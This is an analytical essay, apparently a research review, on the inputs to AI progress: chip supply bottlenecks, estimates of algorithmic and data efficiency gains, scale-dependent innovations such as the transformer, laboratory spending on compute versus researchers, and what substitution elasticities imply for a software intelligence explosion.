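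Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on, also allows an estimate of how much sooner AlexNet could have arrived. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44, while hardware became 11 times more efficient. At that rate, hardware takes about eleven years to improve 44-fold. Researchers with the methods of 2019 could therefore have matched AlexNet on the hardware of about 2001, at a similar cost.

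Knowing the best design in 2001 would have saved researchers a decade of waiting for hardware, but they would still have had no ImageNet. They also could not have found that design then, because some of the 44-fold gain came from architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs, and the hardware for that search did not yet exist.

### Why hardware is slow to respond

Cleverer people could also speed up AI by designing better chips, but even a brilliant design has no effect until factories produce it in large numbers. According to Hooker, developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. A chip is worth making only if people will use it for more than three years.

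Dylan Patel (2026), who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the limit on chip production back to mirrors in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Factories print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and it depends on the German company Carl Zeiss for their mirrors. Dylan Patel expects about 100 of these machines in 2030. Early in 2026, Carl Zeiss did not think anyone would need so many.

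The slow response is striking because the rewards are so large. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that $6 billion spent on factories adds the capacity to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt in operation earns about $100 billion a year. After five years, the first year's chips have run for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion in revenue. Even if data centres, electricity and other costs took half of that, the rest would be more than a hundred times the original investment.

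Dylan Patel replies that news of this demand takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. Giving Carl Zeiss $10 billion would help, but every other supplier would have to expand too, and he does not expect that within the next few years because capital is scarce. He attributes part of the delay to this shortage and to suppliers' caution. Better foresight could have reduced that part, but the time lost while suppliers did not build cannot be recovered.

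More processors are also useless without the other things a data centre needs. According to figures in the interview, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips takes about 61,000 silicon wafers for processors and 170,000 for memory. Packaging plants then have to join the processors and memory together. The chips also need a gigawatt of electricity, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dylan Patel describes people buying power turbines to resell, because some data centres are waiting only for turbines.

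The supply is still growing quickly. Dylan Patel estimates that the world will add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. Computing power is growing faster than the wattage, because the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

Better chip design contributes a lot, but only as fast as factories can deliver the new chips, and sustaining Moore's Law has required ever more researchers. A better algorithm, by contrast, can run on every suitable existing chip as soon as someone has written the software.

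## Measurements of software progress: new ideas or larger scale

Software ought to be the part of AI progress that depends least on new hardware. Most estimates put software progress at several-fold a year, but it is much less clear how much of this comes from new ideas. Some of it comes from better data, and some from a few older methods whose compute savings grow with the size of the training run.

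### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method, which Hernandez and Brown used for image classifiers, is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it has fallen. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to do as well, and calculates that the requirement fell 2- to 5-fold a year.

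This method easily goes wrong because few models reach any given level of performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain every month for a year gives an absurd improvement of more than 200 million-fold.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They started from a scaling law:

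loss = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then assumed that software progress makes each parameter and token count for more every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two gains multiply. If a year's progress is equivalent to 40 per cent more parameters and twice as much text, it is equivalent to 2.8 times as much compute.

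"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen nearly threefold each year. Between 2014 and 2023, the total gain was about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than software did.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho's essay lists 2025 estimates of 16-fold a year by Scher and 3-fold a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, gives 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method. Ho's own guess of 10-fold, with its range from 2 to 50, also covers gains in post-training.

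### Why the estimates are weak

Software progress is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long before AI models get nearly every question right. Progress in post-training is especially hard to measure because companies publish little about the compute it takes. Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

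Another difficulty with the statistical method is that it must estimate how much capability comes from compute before it can credit the rest to software, and a small error in that estimate causes a large error in the estimate of software progress. Suppose capability rises by *k* points whenever compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and by *b* points a year when compute stays the same. A year of software progress is then equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(*b*/*k*). For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates *k* at 0.20 and *b* at 0.26, so the gain is about 4-fold. If *k* were 0.10 instead, the same *b* would imply a gain of more than 13-fold.

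Compute and good software also tend to go together, so a statistical estimate can attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, of the AI evaluation group METR, has argued that this assumption could make their estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is certainly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. It also estimates that the improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold, during a period when compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

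The best reason to believe in a severalfold yearly rate is that different kinds of evidence support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares Ho and colleagues' figure with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold and an estimate of about 3-fold from the falling price of using open models.

These rates are hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, V3's software should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two models have much the same basic design. Ho finds it hard to see how the differences between them could account for such a large gain.

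### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model whose design and training method are almost identical to those of Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to its data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of artificial text in mathematics, programming and other subjects on which developers test their models.

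He compares the two models to two children taking an exam, one who has wandered in from the jungle and one whose parents have prepared it for the exam since birth. The second child does far better even if both are equally able. Developers now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for their models. Two of the companies that organise this work each had revenue of about $1 billion a year.

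Millidge admits he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same compute, to see whether design or data makes more difference. Dwarkesh Patel published a similar experiment in September 2026, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. The experimenters took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

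This supports Millidge, but multiplying the two numbers would overstate the gain. Their product is 44-fold, whereas changing both the data and the recipe improved efficiency by about 57 per cent a year, or 15-fold in six years. Even this combined rate is much slower than 3-fold a year.

The results might also differ in large training runs. Small models have little capacity, so filtering out poor text helps them a lot. Large models can absorb much more, and developers who filter too strictly run short of text and have to repeat it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites research which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. But better recipes may matter more in large runs, because many of the changes were meant to stop such runs from failing. The experiment also left out artificial text and material written by experts, which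 are central to Millidge's argument.

Better data is a different kind of progress from a new algorithm. Getting experts to write examples takes money and knowledge of their subjects, while developers can find good filters by training small models on different selections of text. According to the article, Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI researchers could do much of this testing automatically. When developers use distillation, some of the gain also comes from the compute used on the model being distilled.

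### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find out which ideas mattered. They took a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the innovations made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output, saved about 15 per cent of the compute. Better ways of gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, saved less than 5 per cent. The largest gains, each a little under twofold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to a similar size and from a better method of adjusting the parameters.

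The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together and, based on the separate results, expected the older design to need 3.4 times as much compute. It needed only 1.3 times as much according to curves fitted to many runs, or 2.7 times as much when they compared individual runs. They compare reversing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

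They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer. That gap includes the invention of the transformer and all the later improvements they tested. Adding generous estimates from other studies for the innovations they did not test brings the total to less than 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

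### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The reason is that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. No model can predict text perfectly, and they put the loss that always remains at 1.9. If *C* is compute, the rest of the loss follows these curves:

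transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage, meaning how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, is therefore proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39, where *C* is the transformer's compute. This advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in *C*.

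If this pattern continues, the advantage reaches about 11,600-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues took as the typical size of a notable model in 2025, though the largest runs were far bigger. Gundlach and colleagues add a factor of two for mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network and was used in DeepSeek's V3. Their own total is 21,400-fold.

The table divides this total into doublings, which can be added together. The last line is the remainder after the three larger changes, and it matches the factor of 1.3 from the experiment that reversed four innovations.

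| Change | Gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 846-fold | 9.7 |
| A better balance between model size and data | Nearly 10-fold | 3.2 |
| Mixture of experts | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| All the other innovations tested | About 1.3-fold | 0.4 |
| Total | 21,400-fold | 14.4 |

The first two changes account for about nine-tenths of the doublings, and both are scale-dependent. The second corrected OpenAI researchers' 2020 advice to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, developers with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

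The mistake hardly mattered in small training runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.4 at 10²² and 9.4 at 2 × 10²³. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's experiments and partly to errors in method, such as not counting some of the parameters. More compute for experiments would have helped reveal it, as would a more careful analysis of the experiments OpenAI had already run.

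These results also show that there is no single rate of software progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep training the same modern transformer, with mixture of experts, in ever larger runs. Their software seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer.

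Forethought points out that the total efficiency gain depends heavily on the growth of compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that improvement would still have come from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

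Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested transformers with up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, so the figures for 10²³ are at least five orders of magnitude beyond their data. If the transformer's advantage depends on scale, the rate at which that advantage grows might too.

Small errors in the slopes can also greatly change the estimate. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues lowered their estimate of the total gain by 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. When they then changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, but this test assumes that the curves keep the same general shape far outside the measured range.

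The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a standard training technique, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings might also change the slope, which Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

However, earlier research gives some support for a large advantage. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That comparison used real systems and required no extrapolation, but the gain includes three years of other improvements. Evidence is mixed on whether transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs. A 2021 study of speech models also found that they do, while a 2022 study found little difference between transformers and partly LSTM-based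 designs.

The older observational data cannot settle this question. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was worth only about 7 times as much compute, even at 10²⁵ FLOP, but their main statistical model assumed that every design improves with compute at the same rate. Statistical models in which the rate changed over time fitted the data almost as well. They warn that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in very small runs, and that none of the models they studied showed a gain close to 22,000-fold.

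Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the importance of scale by treating the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, although their estimates of its size differ. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

However, software for small models has improved a lot. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain any of this. Training time can also fall because programmers use the chips better, which doesn't save FLOP. Even so, a 700-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the tiny gains that Gundlach and colleagues found among later innovations, unless better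 data, faster code and methods they did not test account for most of it.

Scale can't explain all recent progress either. Ho notes that AI systems improved a lot in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. By one estimate, reasoning models brought a gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but knows of no experiment that measures how the gain changes with compute.

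### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

Scale-dependent innovations undermine the usual way of separating software from hardware. Economists often measure technological progress as whatever growth remains after they have accounted for labour and capital. AI researchers do something similar: they assume that capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, and work out *A* by dividing *C* by *T*. (*C* here means capability, not compute.)

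Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. While *A* is below *T*, better algorithms raise capability by the full amount of the improvement. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements have no effect until developers have more compute. The table shows an example in arbitrary units.

| Stage | *T* | *A* | *C* | Apparent quality of software, *C*/*T* |
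|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Researchers find better algorithms | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| They find better ones still | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Developers get more chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the third stage, researchers make a tenfold advance that nobody can detect. In the fourth, they discover nothing, but software seems to become ten times better because developers bought chips. Anyone who measured progress this way would credit the researchers with the advance at the wrong time, and would overestimate how much automating their work could achieve if compute stayed fixed. For the same reason, estimates of the returns to research are too high if they attribute all software progress to research effort.

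Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this pessimistic argument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. If compute had stayed fixed, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They would instead have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the kind of technology people develop depends on which resources they expect to be plentiful. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might also look for methods that suit those chips.

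The 700-fold improvement in training a model like GPT-2 is some evidence for this reply because it shows that rapid progress at small scale is possible. But the improvement let researchers reach an old capability with fewer resources, whereas an AI system improving itself would have to reach new ones. The history of the transformer supports the reply less well. The transformer was already the better design on eight chips, so its inventors did not need to foresee today's training runs. Directed research can more easily explain why the field went on to put so much effort into transformers and so little into LSTMs.

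Sanderson and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2025 between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances. They measured a gain of about 1.7-fold from each of two innovations that work in small models, and suggested that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depended on scale. Later writers have disagreed mainly about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Ho expects it to be hard to find many methods that greatly improve models without larger training runs, since researchers would probably have found them already. A vast supply of AI researchers might still find them, and better data might need less additional compute than better algorithms do. Ho puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in one year at 15 per cent.

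Forethought is less sure what the evidence implies. If progress depended on growing compute, it should slow down when compute stops growing. But each increase in scale may also make a new set of methods worthwhile, and past progress is little guide to how many there are or how good they will be. A laboratory that stopped adding chips at 10³² FLOP might have many more ideas left to find than one that stopped at 10²⁷.

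Larger training runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. Suppose a researcher's first transformer wastes nine-tenths of its compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, where a good transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, this one is less efficient than the LSTM, and the researcher may well give up. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, if the extrapolation is right, it is still about a thousand times as efficient as the LSTM, and even a mediocre researcher would almost certainly notice the advantage.

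Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, so researchers need large experiments to rule out bad ideas as well as to notice good ones.

Researchers can get around part of this problem by measuring how fast two designs improve as they grow, instead of comparing them at one size. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia first sold in 2017, and were enough to show that the transformer's curve is steeper. In this case, a well-chosen measurement replaced a lot of compute. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew that transformers work in very large runs. A researcher in 2017 with the same two curves would have had to decide whether to bet that they would continue at larger sizes.

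## Company records: what laboratories spend on researchers and compute

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on researchers and how much on chips, and a bad choice costs them money. Their budgets are therefore evidence of how much they think each input contributes to progress. But most of the records come from investor documents that reached journalists, the stock market filings of two Chinese companies and a few announcements by OpenAI, and economists who use them have to fill large gaps with assumptions.

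### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went into final training runs. The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, however. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research figure $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The figures for the last quarter were projections, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it separates training from research.

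GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the cost of final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. The top of every range gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The finding that most research compute went elsewhere therefore holds even if these estimates are far off.

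Denain and Wu had better spending data for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They still had to estimate the cost of the final runs from each model's training FLOP, chip speeds and rental prices. They estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research compute spending, about twice the share at the other two companies. That figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them.

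Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that companies behind the frontier still have to run costly experiments to find out what works, even when they borrow ideas. Borrowing ought to reduce the number of experiments they need, since they can read the leaders' papers, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, or learn from a rival's success that something is possible. Anthropic says MiniMax, for example, collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Yet Z.ai spent only a slightly larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, with a budget 23 times smaller.

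This supports the view that experiments are a real cost of research, not just a luxury for the richest laboratory. But it overstates how much compute goes into testing ideas, because the budget outside final runs also pays for generating artificial training text and for training models that the company never releases.

### Compute and pay

The table compares spending on research compute with spending on pay, using figures that Epoch AI collected from the two Chinese filings and from press reports about Anthropic.

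| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least 59% |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers all its other costs except inference, because Epoch AI could not separate out pay. The staff figures for the Chinese companies include people who do no research. Compute's share of research spending is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar, older estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

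If a company allocates its budget sensibly, a 70 per cent share for compute means that 1 per cent more compute would increase research effort by about 0.7 per cent, while 1 per cent more labour would increase it by 0.3 per cent. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers implied a compute elasticity of about 0.01, compared with 0.7 here, so AI companies evidently believe that their research depends on compute far more than Intel's did.

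Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's spending shows only what it believes about its inputs, and those beliefs could be wrong. Budgets also show only the value of small changes to the present mix of researchers and compute, not what a company would achieve with the same chips and a thousand times the research labour.

The companies are acting on the belief. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both figures include compute for serving customers, so they may reflect demand for AI as much as research.

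### Compute that does the thinking

A growing share of research compute now runs AI systems that assist researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not disclose the share itself. It must have started below 1 per cent to grow that much, but it could have ended at 1 per cent or at 50. OpenAI also cautions that adoption figures do not measure research progress.

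OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would come to more than $150,000. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked.

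These hours are not equivalent to a researcher's hours, and OpenAI does not treat them as such. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, as a security measure. In the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved other models' runs onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The displaced work was presumably more valuable than what replaced it, or researchers would have run the replacements earlier. But they evidently had other uses for the chips waiting, as one would expect if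 the laboratory had more ideas than chips to test them on.

These agents also make future records harder to interpret, because the number of employees no longer measures all the research labour. The studies below mostly use data from before this change.

### Estimating substitutability from wages and chip prices

To judge how easily thinking can replace experiments, most writers use estimates from other industries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate this from AI company data. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

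Their method relies on how companies react to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher. If it needs both in fixed proportions, it will hardly change the mix. The equation is:

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. The slope σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, companies will use five times as much compute per researcher if σ is 0.7, as in manufacturing, and about 400 times as much if σ is 2.6.

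The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which implies that they are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when estimated by simulation. Even with the larger error, the 95 per cent interval is about 1.3 to 3.9, entirely above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, as Davidson suggested in reply to Greenblatt. They define this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they interpret the result as roughly zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. Extra thinking would then achieve nothing without extra experiments. With the larger standard error,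 however, the interval reaches 0.7, the value for manufacturing.

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

The reversal happens because compute has become much cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment has become much more expensive. At a hypothetical company, wages double over some years, the price of compute falls to a tenth and staff grows tenfold. The size of its training runs and its total research compute both grow 10,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now takes 10,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 1,000 times as much. The company can still run only as many of these experiments as it could at the start.

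| | If the input is raw compute | If the input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in amount per researcher | 1,000 times as much | A tenth as many |
| Change in price relative to wages | A twentieth of what it was | 500 times what it was |
| Elasticity of substitution | ln 1,000 / ln 20 = 2.3 | ln 10 / ln 500 = 0.37 |

Both columns describe the same events. In the first, a 20-fold change in relative prices led to a 1,000-fold change in the mix, so the company seems to switch easily from researchers to chips. In the second, experiments became 500 times as expensive relative to wages, yet the company cut experiments per researcher only tenfold, so it seems unable to do without experiments.

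Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The baseline has somewhat better data. The argument for the other version is that taking training compute into account changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

That test is weaker than it looks because they had no figures for research compute for most companies and years. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The true level was probably much higher, but a constant error leaves σ unchanged. But the assumption means that the second version uses training compute to help explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so any mistake in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation. This makes training compute look like a better predictor than it is and leaves less for prices to explain, which tends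 to push the estimate towards complements.

It also means the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is constant in their data. Whitfill and Wu admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. They also assume that researchers have not become better at learning from small experiments, although this is one of the main ways cleverer researchers could manage with less compute.

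The baseline estimate also depends heavily on one uncertain series of compute prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated those prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements. Even 0.89 would hardly rule out an explosion, because in the CES formula from the earlier section it still allows research to go about 300 times faster with unlimited labour. With data only from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

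Something other than prices may have changed the mix of researchers and compute. Companies learned during these years that larger models work better, and they would have bought more chips per researcher even if chips had not become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu tried to allow for some such influences by using only the part of the wage differences that local pay for skilled workers explains, and they found similar results. This method does not remove the effect of a discovery that made compute more useful everywhere at once. The data also come from only four companies, and the staff numbers include people outside research. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

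### Returns to research

The value of σ determines how high the returns to research must be for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a world where AI systems can do all the research but the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns must be above 1, as in the simple model without compute. If σ is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. If σ is below 1, each discovery must make the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

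Companies' records can also help to estimate the returns themselves. In the simplest model of research, the growth rate of software efficiency is *R*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *R* is research effort and *A* is efficiency. For this rate to stay constant, the boost from growing effort must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. If *g* stands for a growth rate, λ × *g*_R = β × *g*_A, and the returns are:

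λ/β = *g*_A / *g*_R

Cunningham and colleagues calculated returns of about 1 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort.

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this to OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. They used growth rates in natural logarithms, in which 1.1 a year means a threefold increase. They took 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Effort combines compute and staff according to their shares of research spending, and they guessed that compute's share was between 59 and 75 per cent, which Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic broadly support. With a share of two-thirds, effort grows by:

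(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

The returns are therefore 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, just short of the threshold.

But this estimate, like Cunningham and colleagues', includes growing compute. If only labour grows and σ is 1, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The relevant figure is then a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before, assuming that researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

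Returns of 0.32 would still permit a burst of progress that would be a large change for the industry, though far from an explosion. Suppose that automation suddenly gives the company a thousand times its present research labour. On the same assumptions, research at first goes ten times faster, then slows down as ideas get harder to find. It returns to today's pace after some 14 months, by which time software has become about 25 times as efficient. At today's rate, the same gain would take almost three years.

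Other estimates of the returns are mostly higher. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the number of published papers, which gives productive researchers more weight. Forethought's Eth and Davidson divided the rate of improvement in several fields of software by the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli (2026) collects these results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column of the table shows the estimates divided by three, as Ho and Whitfill suggest for a fixed supply of compute.

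| Estimate | Returns | If only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute and staff (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Papers on language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.63 (0.36 to 1.07) |
| Papers on computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 (0.24 to 0.70) |
| Several fields of software (Eth and Davidson) | 1 to 4 | 0.33 to 1.33 |

Most of these figures are above 1 before the division, but afterwards only the upper ends of two ranges are still above 1. The treatment of compute therefore matters more than the choice of estimate.

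All the estimates share a weakness, because nobody knows how much research went into a given improvement. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcuts between layers in transformers, which came from research on images. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips misses the academic work that OpenAI built on. Ho and Whitfill think the true returns could therefore be higher, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories have.

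An error in the other direction is also likely, because the compute figure of 1.3 comes from OpenAI's annual spending, and each dollar bought more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth in spending has to be corrected for changes in prices. If chip performance per dollar rose 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2023, OpenAI's compute grew by 1.7 a year instead of 1.3, and the returns fall to 0.78.

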